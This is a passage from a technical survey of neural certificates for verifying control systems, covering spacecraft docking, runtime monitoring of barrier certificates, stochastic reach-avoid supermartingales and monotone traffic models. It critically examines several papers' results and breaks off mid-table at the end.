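An engineer can write the goal and the unsafe region as simple inequalities, so the network that serves as the certificate should not have to learn them. Mandal and colleagues wrap the network in a few lines of code that return −10 at every goal state and 1.2 at every unsafe state, and evaluate the network only at the remaining states. They call this *filtering*.

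The condition on unsafe states then holds by construction, and the network can take any value there. For the remaining states with V ≤ β, the verifier has to prove that x⁺ is not unsafe and that either x⁺ is in the goal or V falls by at least ε. Filtering also makes training easier near the goal. A network with random initial weights may assign high values to some goal states, so without filtering, training would have to correct steps into the goal that raise V.

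The experiments compare certificates with and without filtering on five square starting regions around the chief, extending 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres from it in each direction. Each method had five runs per square. Without filtering, only one of the 25 runs produced a verified certificate, for the smallest square. With filtering, all five runs succeeded at 2 metres, in 1.9 hours on average, and two of five succeeded at 3 metres. None succeeded at 4 or 5 metres. Mandal and colleagues implemented the unfiltered version themselves because Fossil 2.0 uses slightly different conditions and a different verifier.

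### Composition

To get beyond 3 metres, they divided the task into stages. A toy example shows why this can help. A robot moves 1 metre per step on a track with two parallel 5-metre lanes. It starts at a whole-metre mark in the lower lane, drives left to the end, crosses into the upper lane, and drives right to the goal at the far end.

Let s be the spacecraft's distance from the left end, and let r be 0 in the lower lane and 1 in the upper. A linear certificate has the form V = ks + mr + c. For V to fall, k must be positive when the spacecraft moves left and negative when it moves right, so no linear function can certify the whole trip. A network with hidden neurons can, but the verifier must then determine which neurons are on before and after every possible step.

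Two linear certificates are enough if the engineer splits the trip at the crossing. The first, V₀ = −s, covers the upper lane, with the lower lane counted as unsafe, and falls by 1 at every step. The second, V₁ = s, covers the lower lane and falls by 1 at every step until the robot crosses. For this certificate, the engineer counts every state in the upper lane as the goal, because V₀ already guarantees the rest of the trip. Filtering supplies the values at goal and unsafe states. Docking trajectories often spiral, so they change direction as the robot's path does.

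*Composition* works the same way for the spacecraft. Mandal and colleagues first verify a controller and a certificate V₀ for a small square around the chief. Each later stage i has its own controller and certificate Vᵢ for a larger square, and its goal is the set of states that Vᵢ₋₁ certifies, together with the real docking region. In flight, a switching rule picks the smallest stage whose starting square contains the deputy. That stage's controller runs until the state enters the set that the previous certificate covers, and then the previous stage's controller takes over. Verifying stage i involves Vᵢ₋₁ but no earlier certificate, so the verification queries do not grow with the number of stages.

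The longest chain reached 11 metres in five stages.

| Stage | Starting square extends to (m) | Runs that succeeded | Total time so far, fastest runs (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 of 5 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 11 | 5 of 5 | 5.7 |

The final square has 13 times the area of the first, but the chain took less than six times as long. These times count only the fastest of five runs at each stage, so an engineer would need to run all five in parallel to match them. If the last stage takes its average time instead, the total is 7.7 hours.

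Someone also has to choose the intermediate squares, and Mandal and colleagues give no rule for this. They reached 6 metres in 2.7 hours through stages at 3, 4 and 5 metres, but adding a first stage at 2 metres raised the time to 5.2 hours.

The system verified for the largest square is a fixed set of five controllers with a switching rule. The rule has to evaluate the certificate networks in flight to determine when to switch controllers, so these networks become part of the control system.

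### Successors from 2026

The docking proof assumes that the equations of motion are exact. In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) seek certificates whose guarantees still hold when the dynamics deviate from the model.

*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) extends the idea to robot teams and columns of vehicles, again with Marabou. Each vehicle has its own Lyapunov function, whose value neighbours may temporarily raise, provided that the coupling between vehicles makes all the values shrink together. Training and verification took 2,223 seconds for three vehicles and 7,207 for six, and timed out for thirty. Zhou and colleagues then reused the three-vehicle certificate for 300 vehicles with no extra training or verification time.

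As written, the theorem cited for this reuse does not cover it. The theorem requires a map from the new system into the verified one that sends each vehicle to a different one, and no such map exists from 300 vehicles to three. A corrected theorem could let many vehicles share one model, but it would also have to establish that the coupling among all 300 is stable.

### Checking the certificate in flight

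Henzinger and colleagues avoid most of this work by verifying only the states that the spacecraft may soon reach. In their rendezvous task, a chaser satellite approaches a target and must stay within a region corresponding to its line of sight. The state has six dimensions, three each for relative position and velocity, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. A *monitor*, a program that runs alongside the controller, is given the dynamics and thrust limits but has no access to the controller's internals.

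1. Read the current state.
2. Compute a region that contains every state the chaser could reach within a short horizon, for any thrust within the limits. The region widens with time, so Henzinger and colleagues call it a cone.
3. If the cone contains no unsafe state, wait for the next reading.
4. Otherwise, search between the current state and an unsafe state in the cone for a point where B = 0, and find the linear piece of the ReLU network at that point.
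5. Check the barrier conditions on that piece, then on its neighbours, whose activation patterns differ by one neuron. Continue along the boundary as far as the cone extends.
6. If any piece fails, trigger a fail-safe, such as a switch to a backup controller.

The conditions in step 5 come from exact verification of ReLU barriers. They reduce to a few linear inequalities for a single piece and a linear model of the orbit.

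The monitor must raise an alarm early enough for the fail-safe to work. Let h be the warning time that the fail-safe needs, such as the time a vehicle takes to stop, and let ε now be the time between readings. Henzinger and colleagues prove the monitor sound if each check looks ahead by 2ε + h and finishes in less than ε. For example, if ε = 0.1 seconds and h = 5 seconds, a check that starts at time 0 gives its verdict by 0.1 seconds. That verdict stays in force until the next one arrives, which may be as late as 0.2 seconds. It must still cover the 5 seconds after that, so the check must look ahead to 5.2 seconds. If a check takes longer than ε, the computer can run several in parallel, each with a longer horizon.

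The paper's barrier conditions depend on the controller's choice of thrust, which the monitor cannot see, and the paper does not explain what the check uses instead. If the check requires only that *some* permitted thrust satisfy the conditions, passing it shows that a safe action exists, but a safety filter must still make the controller take it. If the check requires that *every* permitted thrust satisfy them, the result holds for any controller, but very few barriers would qualify. The braking car's correct B fails this stricter test because only full braking is enough at the edge of its safe set.

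### Overhead and detections

Henzinger and colleagues ran the monitor with four barrier networks on 323 flights from random starting states. They also tried to verify each network in advance with SEEV, the exact verifier for ReLU barriers.

| Network (layers × neurons per layer) | SEEV before flight | Flights with an alarm at a horizon of 4 s | 8 s | 12 s | 16 s | 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
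| 2 × 8 | safe, 50 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 8 | safe, 253 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 × 16 | no answer in 2 hours | 5 | 26 | 63 | 113 | 164 |
| 16 × 16 | unsafe, 6 s | 5 | 31 | 68 | 124 | 181 |

The monitor is most useful for the 8 × 16 network, because SEEV had neither proved nor refuted it. SEEV took six seconds to find a fault in the largest network, so an engineer would have rejected that network before launch. Some of the figures are inconsistent. The text reports no detections at short horizons, but the table lists five at 4 seconds. For the 8 × 16 network, the flights with and without an alarm add up to fewer than 323 at every horizon except the shortest.

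An alarm means that the barrier conditions fail somewhere in the cone, though the chaser might never have gone there. A longer horizon widens the cone, which is one reason alarms become much more common. With a 20-second horizon and the largest network, the fail-safe would interrupt 56% of flights. Henzinger and colleagues do not report how many of those flights would have become unsafe without it.

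The average check took less than 16 milliseconds in every configuration, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. But the soundness theorem requires *every* check to finish in time, which an average does not establish. Checks take longest near the boundary of the safe set, where the cone crosses many linear pieces and a late alarm would do the most harm.

### What an engineer knows before launch

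The docking proof shows before launch that the deputy will dock safely from any state in the verified starting region, as long as the model is correct. It requires no real-time checks in flight beyond running the controllers and the switching rule. However, every change to a controller requires hours of new verification.

The monitor lets the engineer replace the controller at any time, but nobody knows before launch whether the chaser will complete the rendezvous or abort halfway. The monitor guarantees only that an alarm will come at least h seconds before the barrier conditions fail on the chaser's path, provided that the cone contains every reachable state and the checks always finish in time.

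Safety also depends on the fail-safe. A backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture, must itself be proved safe from any state where an alarm might occur. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fail-safe may react too late if the system is already close to leaving the safe set.

The two methods can be combined, with verification before launch covering the region where the spacecraft should fly and a monitor detecting departures from it. Counterexamples from a monitor can also improve the networks. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) presents an earlier method that monitors the controller and the certificate together and then repairs them. Monitoring the certificate is also useful for a goal such as docking. A spacecraft that has not docked yet might still dock later, so no finite flight can prove that it never will, but a single step on which V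 fails to decrease shows that the certificate is wrong.

### Monitoring without a model

The cone comes from the same equations of motion as the barrier proof, so an error in those equations can make both wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a monitor that tests the certificate on the real system, whose dynamics may be unknown and partly random. With random dynamics, the certificate's value has to decrease only on average, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence because a single rise doesn't prove the certificate wrong.

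The monitor works by betting against the certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each step, stakes a fraction λ of its wealth on a rise in the certificate's value. A score W, never below −1, measures how much that value changed compared with the change that the condition allows, and the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λW. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ, so the engineer can limit the probability of a false alarm to δ over an entire mission, however long it lasts.

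In their example, a robot climbs a hill, and its certificate allows it to slip backwards on a quarter of its steps. A slip scores ¾ and a forward step −¼. With λ = 0.4, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.9, so the wealth stays the same on average if the robot slips at the permitted rate. If the robot slips half the time, the wealth grows by about 8% per step in the long run. For δ = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, which typically takes about 40 steps at this slip rate.

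This monitor needs a bound on how negative the score can be, but not a sound cone. It detects a violation only from steps the system has already taken, so unlike the rendezvous monitor, it gives no advance warning.

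## Certificates for systems with random disturbances

The kind of certificate that proved the docking manoeuvre safe does not exist for the robot that slips on the hill. Let x be the number of steps between the robot and the summit, and suppose that the robot climbs one step with probability ¾ and slips back one step with probability ¼. A certificate V that decreases on every move would need V(x + 1) < V(x), because the robot may slip from x, and V(x) < V(x + 1), because it may climb from x + 1. No function satisfies both inequalities, even though the robot nearly always reaches the summit.

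Wei and colleagues deal with disturbances by requiring V to decrease even under the largest possible disturbance. Gaussian noise, a common model of random error, is unbounded. If it acts on every state variable, it can move the system from any state to any other in one step with a tiny but positive probability, so no bounded set is invariant. A bounded disturbance causes similar trouble if it is strong but rare. If the worst gust of the year exceeds what a drone's rotors can counter, and several such gusts could come in a row, every state fails the worst-case test. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, add that worst-case reasoning even counts trajectories of probability zero, such as a robot slipping forever, and call this "unreasonably conservative" for many practical purposes.

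### From average decrease to a probability

A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value does not exceed its present value, like the wealth of a gambler in a fair or losing game. Suppose the robot starts 5 steps below the summit and a ditch lies 10 steps below the summit. Let V = 2^(x − 5), where x is the number of steps below the summit, so V is 1 at the start and 32 at the ditch. A climb halves V and a slip doubles it. The expected next value is ¾ · V/2 + ¼ · 2V = ⅞V, so V is a supermartingale even though it doubles on a quarter of the moves.

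This limits the risk of reaching the ditch. In general, suppose that V is nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 at every starting state, and at least λ = 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state, and that its expected value never rises.

1. Follow V along a run, and freeze its value once it reaches λ or the system reaches its goal. The expected value after n steps is still at most 1.
2. Let q be the probability that V has reached λ within n steps. Those runs contribute at least qλ to the expected value.
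3. The other runs contribute at least zero, because V is never negative.
4. So qλ ≤ 1, which gives q ≤ 1 − p. The number of steps does not appear in this bound, so it holds for the whole run, however long.

For p = 0.95, the threshold λ is 20. V must grow twentyfold before a crash, and it can do so in at most one run in twenty. For the robot, the bound on crash risk is 1/32, or 3.1%. The true risk is 0.41%, so the bound is valid but loose. The same inequality limits false alarms from the monitor that bets against a certificate, with the monitor's wealth in place of V.

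If V also falls by at least some ε > 0 on average at every step outside the goal, the run must end. V starts at or below 1 and is never negative, so the average number of steps is at most 1/ε. The system then has probability at least p of reaching its goal without entering the unsafe set. A function with all these properties is called a *reach-avoid supermartingale*. The matching barrier function is B = 1/(1 − p) − V.

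The goal matters more with noise than without it. If the robot had to stay on the hill forever, it would eventually slip ten times in a row and end in the ditch. When the noise never stops, a certificate of this kind can usually prove only that a system finishes its task safely, not that it stays safe forever.

The proof shows that from every starting state in the region, the system succeeds with probability at least 95% over the modelled noise. Random sampling of states gives weaker confidence because it can miss a bad state. The 95% applies to each run separately, so a hundred runs might include five crashes, and it does not cover gusts stronger than those in the model.

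### Learning a reach-avoid supermartingale

Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger trained neural supermartingales in 2022 to prove that a system reaches its target with probability 1, but those certificates had no unsafe set. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added one. Reinforcement learning first produces a controller, and a learner-verifier loop then trains the controller and V together. Each has two hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons. The output of V passes through softplus, a smooth function that is always positive, so V cannot be negative. The loss adds up four penalties:

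- the largest excess of V over 1 among the sampled starting states;
- the largest shortfall of V below 1/(1 − p) among the sampled unsafe states;
- the average amount by which V fails to decrease, with a margin, where the program estimates the expected next value from a few random disturbances;
- a penalty on steep networks, whose Lipschitz constants exceed a set limit.

Training can estimate the expected value of V at the next state from random samples of the disturbance, but a proof needs a guaranteed upper bound. No general formula gives the average of a neural network over noise, so the verifier divides the range of the noise into cells. For each cell, it computes an upper bound on V at the next state and multiplies it by the probability of the cell. The sum of these products is an upper bound on the expected value.

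Suppose the noise runs from −1 to 1 with a triangular distribution that peaks at zero. Four cells of equal width have probabilities ⅛, ⅜, ⅜ and ⅛. If the upper bounds on V are 2, 3, 5 and 9, the expected next value is at most 4.375. A state with V = 4.5 passes, although a disturbance in the last cell could raise V to as much as 9. More noise variables make the calculation slower, since ten cells per variable means a hundred cells for two variables, and the verifier repeats the sum at every state it checks.

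It checks the states on a grid, using the steepness argument that extends a check at one point to its neighbourhood. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the controller, and let every state lie within a distance τ of a grid point. Moving from the grid point to the state changes V by at most τL_V. It also changes the controller's action by at most τL_π, hence the next state by at most τL_f(L_π + 1), and V there by at most L_V times that. If the expected next value at every grid point is below V − τK, with

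K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1),

then V decreases on average at every state in between. With L_V = 10, L_f = 1 and L_π = 2, K is 40, and a spacing of τ = 0.001 requires a margin of 0.04. The verifier checks the starting and unsafe states with interval bounds on whole grid cells.

Žikelić and colleagues tested this on three systems with two-dimensional states, using a time limit of three hours. The table gives the highest probability they proved. For the second column, they trained a 2022-style certificate without regard to the unsafe set, then worked out what it implied about safety. For the last column, they started from a controller with a fifth of the usual initial training.

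| System | Safety considered afterwards | Reach-avoid supermartingale | Starting from a weak controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with limited input | 83.4% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | failed |
| Steering between two obstacles | failed | 90.4% | 80.9% |

When the loop could change only V and not the weak controllers, all three proofs failed. The loop therefore had to repair the controllers as well, and as with docking, each proof covers only the repaired controller.

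These percentages are lower bounds, and at least one is a poor measure of how dangerous the task is. In the linear system, every starting state is within 0.05 of the target, the unsafe states are more than 1 unit away, and noise moves the state by at most 0.01 per step. A constant input of 0.2 towards the target reaches it in one step from every starting state, regardless of noise. The learned controller may not do this, but the gap between 93.3% and certainty is probably due to the verifier's limits.

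### Logarithmic certificates

Higher probabilities are harder to prove because they require a steeper V. For p = 0.999999, V must increase from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe ones. Its Lipschitz constant is at least this increase divided by the distance between the two sets, and a larger constant requires a finer grid.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, presented at the CAV conference in 2025, train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The conditions become

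- V ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- V ≥ ln(1/(1 − p)) at every unsafe state;
- ln E[exp(V(x⁺))] ≤ V(x) − ε outside the goal, wherever V is below that threshold, where E is the average over the noise.

For p = 0.999999, the threshold is now 13.8. The logarithm of the hill robot's certificate is 0.69(x − 5), a straight line that reaches 3.5 at the ditch. The original certificate reaches 32 there, and half of that increase comes in the last step.

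The logarithm also makes the grid check less strict. A small move away from a grid point can raise V at the next state by at most τK, where K now omits the final + 1 because interval bounds cover the change in V at the present state. This multiplies exp(V) by at most e^(τK), so the error is proportional to the present value. A check on exp(V) itself would need a margin at every grid point large enough for the steepness of exp(V) near the unsafe set.

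Badings and colleagues illustrate this with p = 0.9999 and a state where V = 5, so exp(V) is about 148. With K = 20 and τ = 0.001, the direct check requires the expected next value to be below 148 − 200 = −52, which is impossible for a positive function. The logarithmic check requires it to be below 148 · e^(−0.02), or about 145.5. The direct check would need a grid more than 60 times finer along each axis to match that bound.

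Their other improvement is a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network. The usual bound multiplies the largest gains of successive layers, which can be too high when the neurons that respond most strongly have little effect on the output. In their example, the first input enters one ReLU neuron with weight 4 and another with weight −1, and the output weights of these neurons are 1 and 2. The usual bound is (4 + 1) × 2 = 10. Tracking each neuron's influence on the output gives 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6. A further refinement splits each ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half, max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, and lets positive and negative weights cancel in the linear half. This lowers the bound to 4, the true value for this network.

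The next table compares the results with those of a reimplementation of the 2022 method on the same computer. A threshold counts as proved if at least eight of ten runs finished within 30 minutes. The lowest threshold tried was 80%.

| System | State dimension | Highest probability, 2022 method | Highest probability, logarithmic | Mean time, logarithmic (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 42 |
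| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 99.9999% | 175 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% | 137 |
| Steering between obstacles | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% | 137 |
| Triple integrator | 3 | below 90% | 99.9999% | 454 |
| Planar robot | 3 | none | 99.99% | 400 |

Certifying a higher probability takes little extra time with the new method. The linear system took 47 seconds at 80% and 42 at 99.9999%. Most of the gain on the easier tasks comes from the logarithm, since the method reached 99.9999% on three of the four two-dimensional systems without the tighter Lipschitz bounds. The harder layout and the planar robot needed both improvements.

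State dimension is still the bottleneck. In a preliminary test with four dimensions, five of ten runs proved 99.99% within 90 minutes, and the other five failed. The method assumes bounded noise, and every experiment used triangular noise, so its performance under Gaussian disturbances is untested.

### Continuous time and noise that does not stop

A proof about time steps does not cover what happens between them. In continuous time, the standard model of noise is the Wiener process, whose change over any interval is Gaussian and therefore has no bound. This noise adds a term to the average rate of change of V. For a single variable with x′ = f(x) plus noise of strength σ(x), the average rate is

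(dV/dx) · f(x) + ½σ(x)² · d²V/dx².

If f(x) = −x and V = x², then with a constant nonzero σ the expected rate of change of V is −2x² + σ². This is positive near the target, x = 0, because the noise keeps pushing the system away from it. If σ is proportional to x, say σ = 0.5x, the rate is −1.75x², so V falls on average everywhere except at the target.

Neustroev and colleagues verify this condition with interval bounds on V and on its first and second derivatives, splitting any cell where the bounds are too loose. If V is at most a at the starting states and at least b at the unsafe ones, the probability of reaching the target safely is at least 1 − a/b. They tested an inverted pendulum and a random process used in finance, each with two state dimensions. Training needed about 3 verifications for the pendulum, averaging 15 seconds each, and about 11 for the financial process, averaging 21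 seconds each.

They also claim that, with some probability, the system eventually stays in the target set forever. Their theory assumes that the noise vanishes at the target, but the pendulum in their experiment has noise of constant strength. Such noise eventually pushes the pendulum out of any bounded set, so the probability that it stays forever is zero, and this part of the guarantee cannot hold for it.

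*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) also assumes that the noise vanishes at the target, and its example satisfies the assumption. For a probability p, it defines the *probabilistic region of attraction* as the set of starting states from which the system converges to its target with probability at least p. If V is positive away from the target and falls on average throughout the set where V < c, a trajectory from x₀ in that set stays there and converges with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c. The guarantee weakens as x₀ nears the edge of that set. For a guarantee of 95%, V(x₀) must be at most c/20, and for a quadratic V in two dimensions, the states that qualify fill only a twentieth of the set's area.

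To make the certified set large, Su and colleagues train a network W to solve the stochastic Zubov equation, whose exact solution is below 1 precisely where the system has some chance of converging. The loss penalises errors in the equation at sampled states and differences from simulated values. Near the target, where W may break the conditions, a quadratic function V takes over. If V is at most c₁ where a trajectory enters the inner set and the quadratic certificate holds up to c₂, the probability of convergence is at least

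(1 − W(x₀)/β)(1 − c₁/c₂),

where β is the level up to which the solver has verified W. For example, W(x₀)/β = 0.2 and c₁/c₂ = 0.1 give 72%.

Su and colleagues give one example, the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, with noise proportional to the state and a network of three layers of ten neurons. dReal verified a larger region for W than for a sum-of-squares or a quadratic function, but the paper reports neither areas nor solver times. They also found that, with noise, trajectories starting outside the noise-free oscillator's region of attraction can have some chance of converging. In a simulation of 10,000 trajectories from one test point, more than 10% converged.

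## Certificates proved by a training loss of zero

An ordinary training loss covers only sampled states, so the methods described so far need a separate proof after training. Computing the loss from guaranteed bounds over whole sets of states removes that step, because the loss can then reach zero only if every certificate condition holds throughout those sets. CT-BaB, used for the quadrotor, included certified bounds in its loss but still ran a verifier after training. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) omits this final verification.

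### Three penalties

They look for a barrier certificate for a system whose behaviour is already fixed, x′ = f(x). B must be negative on the unsafe set and at or above zero on the starting set, and B′ must be positive wherever B = 0. At every training step, the program computes a guaranteed bound for each condition and turns it into a penalty:

- if B is at most p on the unsafe set, the penalty is max(0, p + ε);
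- if B is at least q on the starting set, the penalty is max(0, −q);
- if B′ is at least rᵢ on the i-th piece of a cover of the surface B = 0, the penalty is max(0, ε − rᵢ), summed over all pieces.

Here ε is a small positive margin. No penalty can be negative, so if the total is zero, each penalty is zero and all the conditions hold. A positive total doesn't refute the candidate, because the bounds may be loose, and it doesn't provide a counterexample.

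### Zonotopes

The bounds come from *zonotopes*. A zonotope is the set of points c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q, where c is a fixed centre, the g's are fixed vectors and each β ranges from −1 to 1. A box is a special case, and in the plane a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel.

A linear layer of a network turns one zonotope into another exactly, by multiplying c and the g's by the weights. For a nonlinear neuron, the program uses a straight line and adds a new β to cover the largest error. The function F(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), from the section on the quadrotor, shows the benefit. Put x = β₁. On this interval ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, so the program encloses it as 0.25 + 0.5β₁ + 0.25β₂. For ReLU(−x) it gets 0.25 − 0.5β₁ + 0.25β₃. In F the β₁ terms cancel, which leaves

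0.7 − 0.25β₂ − 0.25β₃,

a quantity between 0.2 and 1.2. These are the true limits of F, while plain ranges gave a lower limit of −0.8. The two neurons share β₁, which records that they depend on the same x.

As in CT-BaB, the program improves these bounds by gradient descent as it trains.

### The moving surface

The surface B = 0 moves whenever the weights change, so the program has to find it again at every training step. It splits the state space into pieces and discards those in which B cannot be zero. It then uses the shared β's to narrow each remaining piece. Suppose x = β₁ on some piece and the enclosure of B there is 0.3 + 0.5β₁ + 0.1β₂. B can be zero only if 0.3 + 0.5β₁ is between −0.1 and 0.1, which means β₁ is between −0.8 and −0.4. The program can therefore discard the other four fifths of the piece.

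On each remaining piece, the program encloses the gradient of B by working backwards through the layers, encloses f with interval arithmetic, and multiplies the two to get a bound on B′.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues prove that a training step requires a polynomial amount of computation, and conclude that the method scales to high dimensions. But the computation is also proportional to the number of pieces that cover the surface, which they treat as given. For a fine cover of a curved surface, that number generally grows exponentially with the dimension, so the method still faces the usual obstacle to scaling.

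### Thirteen benchmarks

The method produced a certificate in all ten runs on each of 13 systems. The next table compares it on eight of these systems with Fossil and SynNBC, which alternates training with a sum-of-squares check and accepts only polynomial dynamics. Times are means, and success rates below 100% are in brackets.

| Dynamics | State dimension | Surface B = 0 | Set-based training (s) | Fossil (s) | SynNBC (s) |
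|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial (Darboux) | 2 | curved | 5.2 | 5.7 (90%) | failed |
| Exponential and sine | 2 | curved | 19.0 | 0.1 | not applicable |
| Polynomial | 3 | curved | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Linear | 4 | flat | 0.5 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Linear | 6 | flat | 3.1 | 12.2 (70%) | 6.3 |
| Linear | 8 | flat | 1.0 | 47.7 (80%) | 25.6 |
| With sines | 7 | flat | 0.6 | 1.0 | not applicable |
| With sines | 9 | flat | 1.1 | 1.6 | not applicable |

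The paper calls Fossil "consistently slower", but Fossil was faster on four of the 13 systems, including the one with exponential dynamics.

The high-dimensional results are also less impressive than they look. For every system with four or more dimensions, the "network" is a single linear layer, B = w·x + b, so the surface B = 0 is a plane. The gradient is constant, and there are no neurons to enclose. In the linear systems, the starting set is a small box around (1, …, 1) and the unsafe set is a small box around (−2, …, −2), so a plane can easily separate them. PRoTECT, a sum-of-squares tool that uses no neural network, also solved the eight-dimensional case in every run, in 68 seconds. In the nine-dimensional system, the first variable grows at a rate of about 1 and has a range of only 0.6, so every trajectory leaves the states under study within about 0.6 time units, and the proof covers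 only that time.

In the main results, the largest system with a curved barrier has three dimensions. A further experiment added hidden neurons to the barrier for the four-dimensional linear system. The flat barrier always succeeded, in about a second. With one hidden layer of eight neurons, between 40% and 90% of runs succeeded, depending on how finely the program split the surface, and mean times ranged from 47 to 362 seconds. With two hidden layers of five neurons, at most half the runs succeeded.

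On the system with exponential dynamics, a flat barrier never succeeded within 10,000 passes, and neither of the larger networks succeeded with coarse splitting. The perfect record in the main results therefore depends on choosing a network and a way of splitting for each benchmark.

### Monotone systems

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) prove a certificate by reaching zero training loss, without bounding anything over sets. Their loss uses only finitely many states, so the method applies only to systems for which checking those states is enough.

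Write x ≤ y if every variable of x is at or below the same variable of y. A system in discrete time is *monotone* if larger states and inputs always lead to larger next states:

if x ≤ y and u ≤ v, then f(x, u) ≤ f(y, v).

Road traffic can behave like this. If every stretch of a road is at least as crowded as it was at this time yesterday, and at least as many cars enter over the next minute, then every stretch will still be at least as crowded as yesterday at the end of that minute. The unsafe set must also be *upper-closed*, meaning that any state above an unsafe state is unsafe too. One example is the set of states in which some stretch is too crowded.

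Their main theorem is that a monotone system with an upper-closed unsafe set is safe exactly when it has a barrier certificate B that never increases as the state grows. For a safe system, B can be 1 on every reachable state and every state below a reachable one, and −1 elsewhere. A step cannot leave the set where B = 1, because a state below a reachable state y moves to a state below the successor of y. This set also contains no unsafe state, since the reachable state above it would also be unsafe.

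Because B and f both respect the order, the program can check B at the corners of boxes. Each box has a lowest corner, where every variable is at its minimum, and a highest corner. The program covers the starting set, the unsafe set and the whole state space with boxes, and checks that

1. B ≥ 0 at the highest corner of every starting box;
2. B < 0 at the lowest corner of every unsafe box;
3. for every box in the state space, if B ≥ 0 at the lowest corner, then B ≥ 0 at the state that follows the highest corner under the largest input.

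If a state x has B(x) ≥ 0, then B ≥ 0 at the lowest corner of its box as well, because that corner is below x. Check 3 therefore applies. The successor of x is below the successor of the highest corner, so B ≥ 0 at the successor of x too. The loss is the sum of the squared violations of these checks, so they all pass when the loss is zero.

### A road with two segments

One example in the paper models traffic on two consecutive road segments with densities q₁ and q₂, each between 0 and 50. Cars enter the first segment at a rate of 8.3. A segment with density q can send out cars at a rate of 10(1 − e^(−0.1q)) and accept them at a rate of 10(1 − (q/50)³). The flow between the segments is the smaller of what the first can send and what the second can accept. At each step, a segment's density changes by half the difference between its inflow and its outflow. Both densities start at or below 10,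 and the road is unsafe if either exceeds 40.

Alavi and colleagues use one box for the starting set, two for the unsafe set and one for all states with both densities at or below 40. Check 3 fails on the last box. At its corner (40, 40), the first segment can pass on only 4.88, so the next state is (41.7, 37.5), which is unsafe.

They avoid this problem with a *K-inductive* certificate. B must be at or above zero at the first K states of every run, and any K successive states with B ≥ 0 must be followed by another state with B ≥ 0. From (40, 40), the first segment becomes more crowded for a while, but after 100 steps both densities are well below 40. With K = 100, the four boxes suffice, and training took 0.05 seconds.

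With K = 1, their program had to split the state space into 103,000 boxes. They present this as evidence that looking ahead is crucial, but the program splits boxes at random places, and choosing the places better makes the problem easy even with K = 1. From (25, 25) the next state is about (24.78, 24.79), lower in both variables. A proof can therefore use B = 24.9 − max(q₁, q₂) and cut the state space into the square where both densities are at most 25, a box where q₁ is at least 25, and a box where q₂ is at least 25. The square passes check 3, and in the other two boxes B is negative at the lowest corner, so there is nothing to check. B is also positive at (10, 10) and negative at (40, 0) and (0, 40). This proof needs only one evaluation of the dynamics.

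The same shortcut works for any monotone system. If a state p moves to a state at or below p, then every state below p stays below p forever. This follows from a result in *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Saoud and Arcak, 2023), which computes safe sets from the order structure without a neural network. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) also uses no neural network, and gives a procedure that finds the largest possible safe set in finitely many steps when the set of states is finite.

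### Max-Monotone Networks

The network must respect the order whatever its weights are, or the corner checks prove nothing. It is easier to describe through D = −B, a danger score that never falls as the state grows. A network has this property if its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. With ReLU neurons, however, D is then also convex, so the safe set it describes can have no dents. Suppose the two-segment road may have one crowded segment but not two, so that the safe set is an L made of two rectangles. The function

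D = min{ max(q₁ − 40, q₂ − 10), max(q₁ − 10, q₂ − 40) }

is at or below zero exactly on this L. Each max describes a rectangle, and the min joins the two.

A *Max-Monotone Network* generalises this form. Each of several branches computes weighted sums of the state variables, with non-negative weights, and passes the largest sum through a small monotone network with one input. One extra branch uses the largest state variable directly. The output is the minimum over all the branches.

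Alavi and colleagues prove that such networks can approximate any monotone function with bounded slopes as closely as desired. The proof uses one branch per grid point, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with dimension, whereas the large experiments use three branches. On the two systems where the researchers tried other monotone networks of about the same size, only the Max-Monotone Network yielded a certificate within 12 hours.

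### Thousands of dimensions

The largest runs gave these results, averaged over ten runs on a laptop.

| System | State dimension | Steps ahead, K | Samples | Time (s) |
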